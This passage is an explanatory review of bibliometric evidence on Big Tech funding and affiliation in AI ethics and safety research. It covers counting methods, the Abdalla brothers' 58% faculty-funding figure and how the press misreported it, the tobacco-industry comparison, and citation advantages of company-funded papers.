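# Big Tech funding and affiliation in AI ethics and safety research: what the bibliometric evidence shows

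## What the studies count and why it matters

Researchers in AI ethics and safety study whether AI systems treat people fairly, what harm they do and how to make them dependable. Many of these researchers work for the technology companies that build the systems, or have taken money from those companies at some point in their careers. Since the early 2020s, several groups have tried to measure how many, mainly through bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. A group picks a set of papers (everything from one conference, say), lists companies, looks for links between those companies and the authors, and reports a percentage. That percentage can differ tenfold for the same papers, depending on what counts as a link.

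Companies have a stake in what this research finds, because evidence of harm can lead to regulation, and they also hold much of the evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what an AI company can see and an outsider usually can't: logs of how people use its models, reports of safety failures, the data that shaped a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) likens this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Company-funded drug trials tend to favour the company, as *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) notes, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with that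 of tobacco companies.

There is also a decent case for industry ties. Abdalla and Abdalla want universities to curtail them severely, but concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they guard as trade secrets. Another reason is the cost of computing power. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 estimate that training a single language model, of a size that already looked modest by 2023, cost well above $1.3 million. It also cites an older finding that academics with industry funding publish more. Companies employ many of the people who know how the systems work, and joint projects can bring academic ideas into real products.

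### Kinds of company tie

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) sort ties into employment, funding and collaboration (joint work with a company's employees). Employment can mean a current salary, but Abdalla and Abdalla also include past internships, consulting and time as a visiting researcher. Funding can mean a grant to a professor's laboratory, a prize, or the fellowship that paid for the professor's PhD. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) note that a company may also support research without giving money, by lending models, data, computing power or staff expertise.

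A broad definition of industry ties counts a researcher whose salary now comes from Google the same as one who held a Google fellowship as a student fifteen years ago, though their positions are very different. Abdalla and Abdalla defend the broad definition by arguing that repeated, pleasant exposure to a company's view of ethics influences people subconsciously. They say they do not think an old fellowship consciously biases anyone a decade later. The subconscious effect may be real, but their paper counts ties and does not measure it.

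"Big Tech" has no fixed membership, so the studies count different companies. Abdalla and Abdalla chose fourteen after discussions and a vote among outsiders, including Huawei, Uber and OpenAI but not Oracle, Cisco or Netflix. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues use four owners of social media platforms (Meta, X, Google and Microsoft). Strauss and colleagues use five AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Gnewuch and Ruas have "Big Tech" in their title but count every funder that is neither public nor non-profit, a list of more than 3,000 names.

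### Where the data come from

Affiliations, the employers that authors name under a paper's title, are the easiest data to collect. Databases hold millions of them, including Scopus, a commercial database with broad coverage of journals and conferences, and OpenAlex, a free and open alternative. An affiliation shows little more than who employed the author when the paper came out, so a professor with a large company grant looks independent. Aitken and colleagues relied on affiliations and did not read acknowledgements or CVs, so they call their figures a lower bound.

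The databases also have gaps and errors. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) reports that OpenAlex had no affiliation text for some papers, and spot checks against the published articles also found mistakes in Scopus. Some gaps particularly affect studies of AI companies. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, which omits work that appears only on company websites, so they had to collect them from Anthropic's site. The version of Scopus that Gnewuch and Ruas used lacked NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, so they substituted another conference.

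Acknowledgements, where authors thank their funders, are more direct evidence of funding. But some authors leave funders out, and habits differ greatly between fields. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, gathered earlier surveys in which the share of papers naming a funder ranged from 3% in the philosophy journal *Mind* to 94% in the biology journal *Cell*. Philosophers also need less money, so omission explains only part of that gap. The one comparison for technology companies comes from Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues. They found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but only 472 papers by independent academics in OpenAlex that acknowledged Meta. This suggests that some acknowledgements are missing, but it can't show how many, because it compares people with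 papers.

Databases also miss some of the funders that papers name. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) checked a random sample of 250 articles by hand and found that Web of Science, another commercial database, had recorded an average of 78% of the funders named in each article. The average was 68% for both OpenAlex and Dimensions, based on 100 articles each. False entries were much rarer, since on average at least 88% of the funders that each database listed were correct. So when a database lists company funding for a paper, the paper very probably had it, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it had none. OpenAlex's coverage may improve, because until 2025 it relied on funding data registered by publishers, and it planned to start searching the full text of papers in 2026.

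CVs cover the longest period, because they can show old jobs, prizes and fellowships that no single paper would mention. Someone has to find and read them, which keeps samples small, and many academics don't post one. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded those academics as "unknown". They treated every CV they found as complete, so they counted a professor who had omitted a company award as not having received it. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues tested the other sources by comparing the years of company funding on journal editors' CVs with published funding statements and companies' own lists of awards. Only 14% of the funded years appeared in those sources. The sample was small and the margin of error runs from 5% to 25%, but even at 25%, three in four funded years would be missing. Unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats, consulting, and joint work that never led to a publication are missing from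 nearly every public source.

The remaining source is the competing-interest statement, in which authors declare anything that could affect their judgement, or seem to. It should be the best source, but what it contains depends on the publisher's rules and on what authors think worth declaring. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on computer processing of human language, does not require one. Journals that do require one set different periods for it to cover: the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues came across papers whose authors thanked a company for funding and then declared no competing interests.

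### One paper under seven rules

A hypothetical paper on bias in hiring software has four authors. Ana works for Google. Ben is a professor whose only company funding was a Google grant that ended four and a half years before the paper was published. Chen works at Ben's university and Dora at another, and neither has ever had a company tie. The acknowledgements list only a public science agency.

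| Rule | How the paper counts | Who uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author from a company | Company-linked, as a whole paper | Bosten and Kleinberg; Aitken and colleagues |
| Most authors from companies | Not company-linked | Aitken and colleagues, as a check |
| All authors from companies | Not company-linked | Bosten and Kleinberg, as a side figure |
| Each author carries an equal share | One quarter company | Strauss and colleagues |
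| Each organisation carries an equal share | One third company | None of the studies named so far |
| Company named as a funder | Not company-linked | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| Any author with any tie, at any time | Company-linked, through Ana and Ben | Abdalla and Abdalla, for journal commentaries |

The two rules in the middle of the table are forms of fractional counting, which Waltman and van Eck (2015) set out in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*. Under full counting, every organisation on a paper gets credit for the whole paper. Google, Ben and Chen's university, and Dora's university would each get 1, for a total of 3. Fractional counting makes the credits add up to 1. Each of the four authors counts for 1/4, so Google gets 0.25, Ben and Chen's university gets 0.5, and Dora's university gets 0.25. Citations divide the same way.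 If forty later papers cite this one, Google gets credit for ten of the citations.

Sharing by organisation instead gives each of the three 1/3, which raises Google's share from 0.25. Waltman and van Eck prefer to share by author. Their example is a paper with nine authors from one organisation and a tenth from another, where an even split would almost certainly misstate who did the work. Methods also differ in how they count authors with two employers. If Ana also held a post at a third university, Waltman and van Eck would halve her quarter and leave Google with 0.125. Strauss and colleagues allow one affiliation per author and look first for an institution on their own list, so if Ana's university were not among the six they study, Google would keep the full 0.25.

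How a study counts company papers can change its results a lot. In Bosten and Kleinberg's set of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65% have at least one company author and 2.68% have only company authors. Strauss and colleagues' sample shrank by about two-fifths when they counted fractionally. But when Aitken and colleagues replaced the one-author rule with a majority rule for their 100 papers, their main results changed only slightly.

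The definition of a company can matter just as much. Bosten and Kleinberg put the share of 2022 papers with a company author at 36%, using the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive. Aitken and colleagues give 13.3% for the same archive and year, citing an earlier count by one of them, Mohamed Abdalla, and a different team. Bosten and Kleinberg labelled anything that looked like a for-profit firm as industry. If the earlier count used a narrower list, that would explain much of the gap, though neither paper discusses it.

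The best counting rule depends on the question. Counting every paper with at least one company author shows where a company could have influenced the work, while fractional counting better measures companies' share of the field's research. Both methods consider only where authors work, so they miss Ben's grant. If Ana were no longer an author, that grant would be the paper's only remaining tie. It would be recent enough to call for a declaration under the rules of *Science*, but not those of *Nature* or *PNAS*.

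### What a tie might change

A company tie could affect a paper's topic, framing or critical stance. The topic is the question the researcher chose. Someone studying false news on social media can ask why users share it or how the platform's design spreads it, and the second question is more awkward for the platform's owner. Framing is how the paper sets up the problem once the topic is chosen. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a workshop, organised by Google researchers, that dealt with privacy mainly as protecting data from attackers and much less as a human right.

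Critical stance is whether a paper finds fault with a company, its products or the policies it prefers. It depends partly on technical decisions that few readers notice. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give an example from Meta involving the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if no real effect existed. In research on benefits to users' well-being, Meta's own researchers accepted results with p below 0.1. A joint project with academics on the 2020 US election found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with p = 0.015. Correcting for the number of tests raised p to 0.076, and the project treated the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but the complaint is that possible harms had to meet a stricter standard than benefits.

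Topic is much easier to study on a large scale than framing or stance, because software can sort papers by their titles and abstracts. Judging framing or stance usually requires someone to read the papers, and fewer studies attempt it. Where company-linked papers differ from others, the difference may be partly due to selection, meaning that companies fund or hire people who already held certain views or interests, and partly due to influence, meaning that the tie changed what a researcher did.

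## Faculty funding at four universities

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of 33 computer science professors who had written about AI ethics and found that 19 of them (58%) had received a grant or award from one of fourteen companies at some point in their careers. The 58% is the most quoted number on company money in AI ethics, but it is usually given as the share of AI ethics professors who take money from Big Tech, which is a broader claim. The Abdallas, who are brothers, were graduate students at the time, Mohamed at the University of Toronto and Moustafa at Harvard Medical School. They posted a first version of their paper in October 2020 and published the final one in 2021.

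### How the brothers counted

The study covered two private universities (MIT and Stanford) and two public ones (Toronto and Berkeley), with one of each type on each side of North America. Its sample was all 267 tenure-track research professors listed on the computer science departments' websites, excluding retired and teaching staff.

The brothers counted a professor as working on AI if the department's page listed it among the professor's interests, and on ethics if the professor had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between 2015 and April 2020. They then searched websites and CVs for three kinds of company tie. Direct funding meant any grant or award to the professor. Graduate funding meant a PhD fellowship or postdoctoral post that a company had paid for. Employment included internships. They recorded each kind of tie as yes, no or unknown.

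The companies were Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, OpenAI and Element AI, a Canadian start-up. The brothers kept the list short on purpose because adding a company could only raise their totals, though a longer list could also widen or narrow the gaps between groups of professors.

"Ethics faculty" here therefore includes computer scientists with one fairness paper in five years but excludes philosophers and lawyers at Stanford who write only about AI. The tables also don't show what a grant was for or when the professor received it. A professor who won a Google award for database research in 2008 and co-wrote a fairness paper in 2019 would count among the 19.

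### What they found

The three groups in the table overlap. Each range covers the whole group, including professors whose ties the brothers could not determine. The low end is the result if none of those professors had a tie, and the high end is the result if all of them did.

| Group | Professors | Direct funding, where known | Range for whole group | Any tie, where known | Range for whole group |
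|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56–93% |
| At least one ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

Abdalla and Abdalla note that both percentages are higher for ethics faculty than for computer scientists in general. But the direct funding rates for ethics and AI faculty differ by less than a percentage point. The brothers included the AI group because companies' demand for AI research of every kind could alone explain why they fund people who also write about ethics. In a podcast interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Mohamed Abdalla said that the figure "remains at 58%" when one moves from AI to ethics.

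Subtracting the AI group from the total leaves 66 professors outside AI with known funding, of whom 29 (44%) had company money. Company funding may well be more common in AI than in the rest of computer science, although a 14-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. Writing about ethics was not associated with any further increase. The survey gives no sign that companies seek out ethics researchers in particular. This matters for the concern that companies fund ethics research in order to steer it, but less for the concern that many people who judge these companies' products have had money from them.

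Google was the most frequent funder, with 44 entries in the brothers' tally. Microsoft had 25, Amazon 14, IBM and Facebook 13 each, and Nvidia 9.

### How firm the 58% is

The biggest gap in the data is missing funding information for 16 ethics professors, about a third of the group, whose websites did not give enough detail. If none of them received company funding, the share is 19 of 49, or 39%. If all of them did, it is 35 of 49, or 71%. The paper reports the 39% figure next to the 58%, but hardly anyone repeats it.

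The ethics share is based on only 33 professors. If they were a random sample of similar professors elsewhere, a 95% confidence interval (a range built by a method that contains the true value 95 times in 100) would run from about 41% to 73%. But they are the people with informative websites in four elite departments, so the interval is only a rough guide to how much a percentage based on 33 people can vary. Two fewer funded professors would have brought the ethics share down to 52%, the same as for computer science as a whole. Berkeley supplied 14 of the 33, and 7 of them had direct funding, compared with 12 of the 19 at the other three universities.

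The way professors are classified as "known" also raises the share of that group with company funding. One line on a web page about a Google award is enough to classify a professor as funded, but ruling out company funding requires a much fuller page. A professor with a sparse page therefore counts as known if the page mentions company money and as unknown if it doesn't.

The effect is stronger for ties of any kind, because a "no" then requires full information on funding, student years and past jobs, while a "yes" still requires only one known tie. Of MIT's nine ethics professors, two were a "yes" on direct funding, two were a "no" and five were unknown. On ties of any kind, two were a "yes", none were a "no" and seven were unknown. Both professors who had been a "no" became unknown, presumably because their pages left out earlier parts of their careers. Across all four universities, only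 one of the 49 ethics professors was a definite "no" on ties of any kind. The well-known 97% figure is therefore less reliable than the 58%, and "at least 65%" is a safer way to put it.

The count is also wrong in the other direction, because professors who left a company award off their CVs were recorded as having no company funding. Nobody knows which error is larger.

The table of AI faculty with any tie also contains a mistake. Its Stanford and Berkeley rows are identical to those for ethics faculty, so the four universities add up to 61 yes, 6 no and 36 unknown, instead of the stated 75, 10 and 50. The totals are probably right, because subtracting the other two universities leaves 62 AI professors at Stanford and Berkeley, the same number as in the table on direct funding. Most likely someone pasted in two rows from the wrong table, and the 88% figure, which is based on the totals,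 still holds. In the tally of funders, the university figures for Microsoft and IBM each differ from the stated total by one, which does not materially affect the results.

### Commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*

The paper has a second count, which readers often confuse with the first. The brothers wanted to know who was shaping the debate about AI ethics outside computer science, so they searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries published after 2015. The search terms paired "machine learning" with fairness, bias, ethics, racist or disparity. They found 68 pieces and kept 51 after removing those by the journals' own journalists. Seventeen of the 51 dealt with AI and its effects on society, and 10 of these (59%) had at least one author who had ever had a tie to a company on the paper's list, including faculty awards and past consulting.

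Abdalla and Abdalla describe the 17 position papers as all those "ever published" on the subject, which is too strong because their search covered only papers published after 2015 and depended on the phrase "machine learning". The 59% figure also depends heavily on how many authors each paper had, because one author with a tie is enough to make a paper count as company-linked. If one researcher in five had a tie, a paper with a single author would have a 20% chance of counting as company-linked, and a paper with five independently chosen authors would have a 67% chance. Abdalla and Abdalla don't report how many authors the papers had, so the 59% can't be converted into the share of authors with ties.

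### How the figures changed in the retelling

Readers who saw these results in the press probably saw them misreported. The Washington Post's *Big Tech funds the very people* (2023) merged the two counts. According to the passage that Slashdot's *How Tech Giants Use Money, Access To Steer Academic Research* (2023) reproduces, 33 professors with traceable funding had written on AI ethics for *Nature* and *Science*, and all but one had a financial tie to the tech giants. The 33 were actually computer scientists at the four universities who had written on AI ethics in any publication. The technology news site VentureBeat kept the condition about known funding but applied "nearly 60%" to the faculty as a whole, for whom the figure is 52%.

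More often, sources omit the condition entirely. *The paper has been very divisive*, Williams's 2021 interview with Mohamed Abdalla for the *New Statesman*, gives 58% as the share of all the ethics faculty surveyed, but the correct figure is 39%. *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* (Sirota) and *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) also omit the condition.

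The Abdalla brothers are partly to blame. Williams and Sirota both quote them as writing that ethics faculty are "looking to Big Tech for money", which suggests a current habit, although a single award at any point in a career was enough to be counted. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Mohamed Abdalla did not mention the faculty whose funding was unknown and spoke of 58% of the people trying to answer the hard questions about AI and society.

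As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the survey, at these universities or elsewhere. The report by Hassanpour and colleagues is a student course report that summarises the literature and contains no new count, although its title suggests a replication at another university. The closest successor is *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), on Big Tech in research on language processing. Its instructions for coding CVs are more careful in some ways. Coders must name the company behind every grant, so that two Google grants count as two, and must separate visiting posts from ordinary jobs. But it covers a different group of researchers, so it can't update the 58% figure, which still describes the spring of 2020, before Anthropic existed. The survey could be repeated, since the brothers offered their data to anyone who asked.

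### The comparison with tobacco

Most of the paper compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. The brothers use this comparison to argue that the ties they counted are dangerous.

In 1952, *Reader's Digest* reported on research linking smoking to lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes fell. Tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and in 1954 ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration. They also set up a fund for independent scientists, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986, the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers.

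Internal documents later released through lawsuits showed that lawyers, more than scientists, had decided who got the money. They turned down proposals that accepted that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. They paid for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and for basic cancer research unrelated to tobacco. Much of this science was good, which also made it useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the Council had supported.

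Abdalla and Abdalla draw four aims from this history and look for each in the technology industry. The first is to look responsible, for which they cite the Partnership on AI and Google's boast of more than 75 papers on responsible AI in one year. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found the partnership in 2016, and by one insider's account its university and non-profit members had no power.

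The second aim is to influence what universities do. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its money from a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling cigarettes to a minor. The brothers have no equally clear example involving a technology company. They point to companies' sponsorship of AI conferences and to the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry. They say the institute has kept largely quiet about its sponsors' ethical problems, but this is weak evidence of influence because silence can have many causes.

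The faculty survey relates to the third aim, which is to steer the questions that individual scientists ask. The fourth is to find friendly academics and make use of them. Through a scheme called Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no past links to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The paper's title alludes to this scheme, replacing the white coat with the hoodie that computer scientists wear. As a parallel, the brothers describe how Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

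That last example came from an earlier investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. It found 330 papers published between 2005 and 2017 that dealt with policy questions of interest to Google and had some form of Google funding. Google had funded the academics directly in 54% of cases, and in the rest they worked for, or had links to, organisations it funded. Nearly two-thirds did not disclose the money. The tally is closer to the fourth aim than the faculty survey is, because it covers papers on Google's own policy concerns. But the group looked for Google-funded papers, so its tally doesn't show what share of all papers on those concerns Google paid for.

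The comparison with tobacco is weakest on whether funding changes research. Researchers studying the tobacco industry compared sponsored symposia on second-hand smoke with unsponsored ones and found the sponsored ones more skewed and of poorer quality. Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that nobody could do the same for AI, because there were no events without Big Tech sponsors to compare. No lawsuit had forced the companies to release their files either. The brothers can therefore show that company money reaches a large share of AI researchers, but their evidence that such money distorts research comes mostly from another industry.

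The brothers qualify their comparison with tobacco. They write that most people think Big Tech has been good for society on balance, that they do not mean to question anyone's integrity, and that their figures show a "perceived, if not intended" conflict of interest. Williams reports that they also told readers the analogy was partly a provocation, meant to draw on the disgust people feel at tobacco money. These qualifications are hard to reconcile with the abstract of the 2020 version, which describes Big Tech as "actively distorting the academic landscape to suit its needs". The brothers toned down other passages before publication. "Group-think" in the fairness field became a "concentration of influence", and a call to view corporate initiatives with cynicism became advice to learn from the experience of other fields.

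In the interview, Mohamed Abdalla explains how company funding can shape research without a conspiracy. The people who award a company's grants have usually risen through its ranks, so they tend to share its outlook and sincerely prefer proposals that share it too. Professors need grants to get tenure, and ITPro Today cites Abdalla as saying that industry grants often pay for PhD students' research. Professors therefore adjust their questions to what will get funded. A survey that records only whether a funding tie exists can't distinguish this influence on professors from companies' selection of like-minded proposals.

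### Criticism and replies

Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that reactions to the paper were very divided, and academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". A 2020 NeurIPS workshop set up by researchers worried about AI and the concentration of power accepted it.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said a common objection was that researchers know who pays them and can allow for their own interests, and that it is unfair to assume they won't criticise a company that funds them. Several company employees have openly criticised their employers' technology. He replied that declaring a conflict of interest does not remove it, and that computer scientists seemed to be alone in thinking otherwise. Some public health researchers go further and want to end financial relationships with industry wherever possible, a policy known as sequestration.

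That is a good answer to the claim that disclosure is enough, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection, which is whether researchers with company money really are less critical. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who was about to join Berkeley's faculty and had said she would refuse Google's money, offered a way to reconcile the two positions. She said on a panel covered by VentureBeat that one person may manage to keep funding and judgement separate, but if a whole field takes money from the same source, its work will drift towards what that source wants. Interviews by The Washington Post are consistent with this. Most academics who study technology said the companies did not influence their work, but two dozen professors said control over funding and data gave the companies a "soft power" that shifted their fields' targets in small ways. Both groups could be right, though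 people are bad at recognising their own biases.

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher, argues nearly the opposite about philosophers with ties to the AI industry. It holds that they have a conflict of interest, but not a significant one, because most work in AI ethics is already negative and the profession rewards criticism. If so, these conditions would work against the influence of company money. The argument applies poorly to the Abdallas' sample of computer scientists. Computer scientists' careers depend more on grants, and the Abdallas describe their fairness research as mostly a search for technical fixes.

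Google had defended its academic funding some years earlier, after the watchdog's report on its policy papers. In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, the company described its grants as a supplement to public and university money and listed disclosure among its principles. According to Mohamed Abdalla, it also objected that the watchdog got much of its money from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla argued that anyone who distrusts research about Google because of Oracle's money should also distrust research about AI because of Google's.

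He was an intern at Google in 2017 and received some of his funding from the Vector Institute, so he too would count as having a tie under the broadest definition in his own survey. He and his brother disclosed this in the paper, and he told the interviewer that he could not claim to be a clean slate.

The brothers want every researcher to post a full funding history online and universities to publish a position on company grants. They also suggest moving AI ethics out of computer science departments, much as bioethics separated from medicine. Mohamed Abdalla did not conclude that individual researchers should turn down company money, because those who did would lose grants and jobs to less scrupulous colleagues, and critics would gradually disappear from the field. He also proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but told Williams he did not expect it to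 happen because so many senior computer scientists have close links to the companies.

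## Company money acknowledged in machine learning papers

The Abdallas looked at professors' whole careers, which limited them to a few hundred people. Other researchers use software to search papers for companies that the authors thank or work for. This method misses most old ties, but it can cover tens of thousands of papers. It therefore gives a baseline for AI research in general, which is needed to tell whether a figure for ethics or safety research is unusually high.

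### One academic paper in five names a company

One such count covers NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, three leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision, from 2015 to 2019. The researchers downloaded 10,807 papers and managed to search 10,772 of them. Their script looked at the top of each paper, where authors give their affiliations, for terms from two lists. The academic list included "Universi", "College" and "MIT". The company list had just under forty names, from Adobe to Yandex. (One of them, Data61, is actually part of Australia's public research agency.)

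Academic papers, meaning those that matched only the academic list, numbered 6,802. Another 731 papers matched only the company list, about 2,200 matched both, and roughly a tenth matched neither. The share of papers with both kinds of affiliation grew by 3.8 percentage points a year, while the purely academic share shrank by almost the same amount.

The script then searched the acknowledgements of the purely academic papers for the same company names. It found a readable acknowledgements section in 5,373 of them (79%). Roughly 20% of the academic papers named a company, with no clear trend over the five years. That 20% is probably a share of the papers with readable acknowledgements, which would make it about 16% of all the academic papers.

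A company's name in the acknowledgements does not always mean that the company gave money. The script could not distinguish a professor with a large Google grant from one who received a free graphics card from Nvidia, or from one who thanked a friend at Microsoft for comments. It also missed companies that were not on the list and any funder the authors left out. The researchers describe their results as general trends, not exact numbers.

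They also searched all the papers for "conflict of interest" and "disclosure", and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only 3 of more than 10,000. The script had linked a fifth of academic papers to a company because those papers named it, so they were not hiding the connection. They lacked a separate conflict-of-interest statement, but few authors add one unless a conference asks. The search also left out "competing interests", the term that NeurIPS has used in its own rule since 2020. The figure of 3 therefore reflects the customs of these conferences more than any dishonesty by authors.

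### Do company papers ignore social impact?

The same researchers compared how often academic and industry papers used words connected with the effects of AI on society. Seven of the words came from the social impact category at NeurIPS 2020: safety, fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, anonymity and security. The researchers added "ethic" and "explainab" to catch words such as "ethical" and "explainability". Use of these terms rose by 3.3 percentage points a year. The difference between academic and industry papers was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 5.6).

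The interval includes zero, so the researchers conclude that industry papers do not lag behind on social impact. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a five-point gap fits the data about as well as no gap, though a ten-point gap is unlikely. The method can detect differences of that size, since industry papers were 11.2 points ahead in using "adversarial" and "reinforcement", terms for technical topics that were becoming fashionable.

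The result therefore counts against the idea that company researchers avoid the vocabulary of social impact, at least at these conferences. It is much weaker evidence of what they use that vocabulary to say. A paper on protecting a company's model from hackers uses the word "security", and so might a paper arguing that nobody should sell the model. The researchers who did the study accept that word counts cannot show which group is more ethical, and note that they left out the specialist conferences on AI ethics.

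The result is also weak evidence about the effect of funding. The comparison leaves out the roughly 2,200 papers with both academic and company affiliations, and it counts papers with only academic affiliations as academic even when they acknowledge company support. If company money discouraged professors from writing about social impact, the academic figure would be lower, which could hide a difference between independent and company-linked work.

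### Company funders in Scopus

Gnewuch and Ruas studied 49,811 papers from ten conferences on AI, machine learning, computer vision, language processing and web search. They took funders' names from Scopus, which extracts them from the papers' acknowledgements. Their abstract gives the period as 1998 to 2022, but the papers from 2018 to 2022 alone total 49,811, so the longer trend must include more papers.

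Deciding which funders were companies was the harder task. Some important AI companies rarely publish at conferences, so Gnewuch and Ruas also collected funders from papers one or two citations away from the conference papers. This gave them 78,333 names. One person looked up the roughly 4,200 most frequent names, which accounted for 74% of all mentions, and classified 382 as companies. Merging variants of the same name, such as "Google" and "Google Cloud", left 216 companies.

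Software then compared the remaining names with those 216 and added 2,754 close matches. The list of more than 3,000 "Big Tech" funders therefore consists mostly of different names for the same 216 companies. A start-up that had funded five papers would appear on it only if its name resembled one of the 216.

Company-funded papers made up 0.6% of the total in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, before falling to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving away from conferences and publishing on their own websites or preprint servers, as Meta did with its LLaMA language model. This is a weak explanation for a fall in acknowledged funding, because employees seldom thank their own employer for a grant and losing their papers would barely change the count. The share of papers with a company author at language conferences also peaked in 2022, according to Bosten and Kleinberg.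 Gnewuch and Ruas also mention cost-cutting, which would more directly explain a drop in grants to universities. The two-point fall could also come partly from gaps in the records.

They call their figures a lower bound, partly because acknowledgements and Scopus's records have gaps, and partly because in-kind support often goes unrecorded. They also counted a funder as a company only if they could confirm that it was one. Software can match unrelated names, which causes some overcounting, but they set a strict threshold to limit this.

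Over the five years from 2018, about 10% of papers had company funding, half the rate in the search of acknowledgements at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods, since that search counted any mention of a listed company and covered only academic papers. A reasonable baseline is that between a tenth and a fifth of AI research papers openly acknowledge company support. This is far below the 58% of AI ethics professors with known funding histories who had ever received company money, but that figure covers whole careers rather than single papers.

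### The citation advantage

Company-funded papers receive more citations than others, so they may influence the field more than their number alone would. Gnewuch and Ruas divided the papers from 2018 to 2022 into three groups. The h5-index in the last column is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers from those five years have at least *h* citations each.

| Funding recorded in Scopus | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
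|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. The gap between company-funded papers and those with no recorded funder is much wider but harder to interpret, because the latter group probably includes many papers written entirely by company employees, as well as papers whose funders Scopus missed.

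The abstract instead reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The percentages are not comparable because the threshold for a highly cited paper differs between groups, at 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. The h5-index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, so a small group tends to get a higher percentage than a large one even if their papers are cited equally often. The medians are a much better measure of the advantage.

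Gnewuch and Ruas overstate how much of the variation in citations funding type explains. They report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and write that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, or 1.8%. They also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups have equal spread and does not produce a correlation. The difference between the medians is still large, but knowing who funded a paper is little help in predicting its citation count.

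The researchers who searched NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR papers found a similar advantage for papers written by company employees, which had more citations than academic papers in every year from 2015 to 2019. They report a coefficient of 1.03 and add that it has no direct interpretation, but in the usual form of their model it would mean that industry papers had about 2.8 times as many citations.

Neither comparison shows that company money makes a paper more influential. Companies hire successful academics, who already have readers, and probably prefer to fund well-known professors. Some company-linked papers also introduce tools that thousands of other researchers use and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning that Meta created. Researchers may cite PyTorch only because they used it.

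In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to track ideas as well as citations. They treated recurring phrases in abstracts as "memes" and measured how readily each one spread, using a "sticking factor". If 200 papers cite earlier work containing a phrase, and 50 of them use the phrase themselves, its sticking factor is 0.25. The researchers calculated this separately for cited papers from Big Tech, from universities and from both together, to see whose use of a phrase was most likely to catch on.

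The most contagious phrases were spread about equally among the three groups, and the most cited papers were joint work between Big Tech and universities. Giziński and colleagues conclude that talk of Big Tech dominating AI research is oversimplified. They have a point about companies acting alone, but two of their three groups include Big Tech authors, so an equal split still gives these companies a large role. Joint papers may also be a company's most direct way to influence academics.

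### Insularity and recent references

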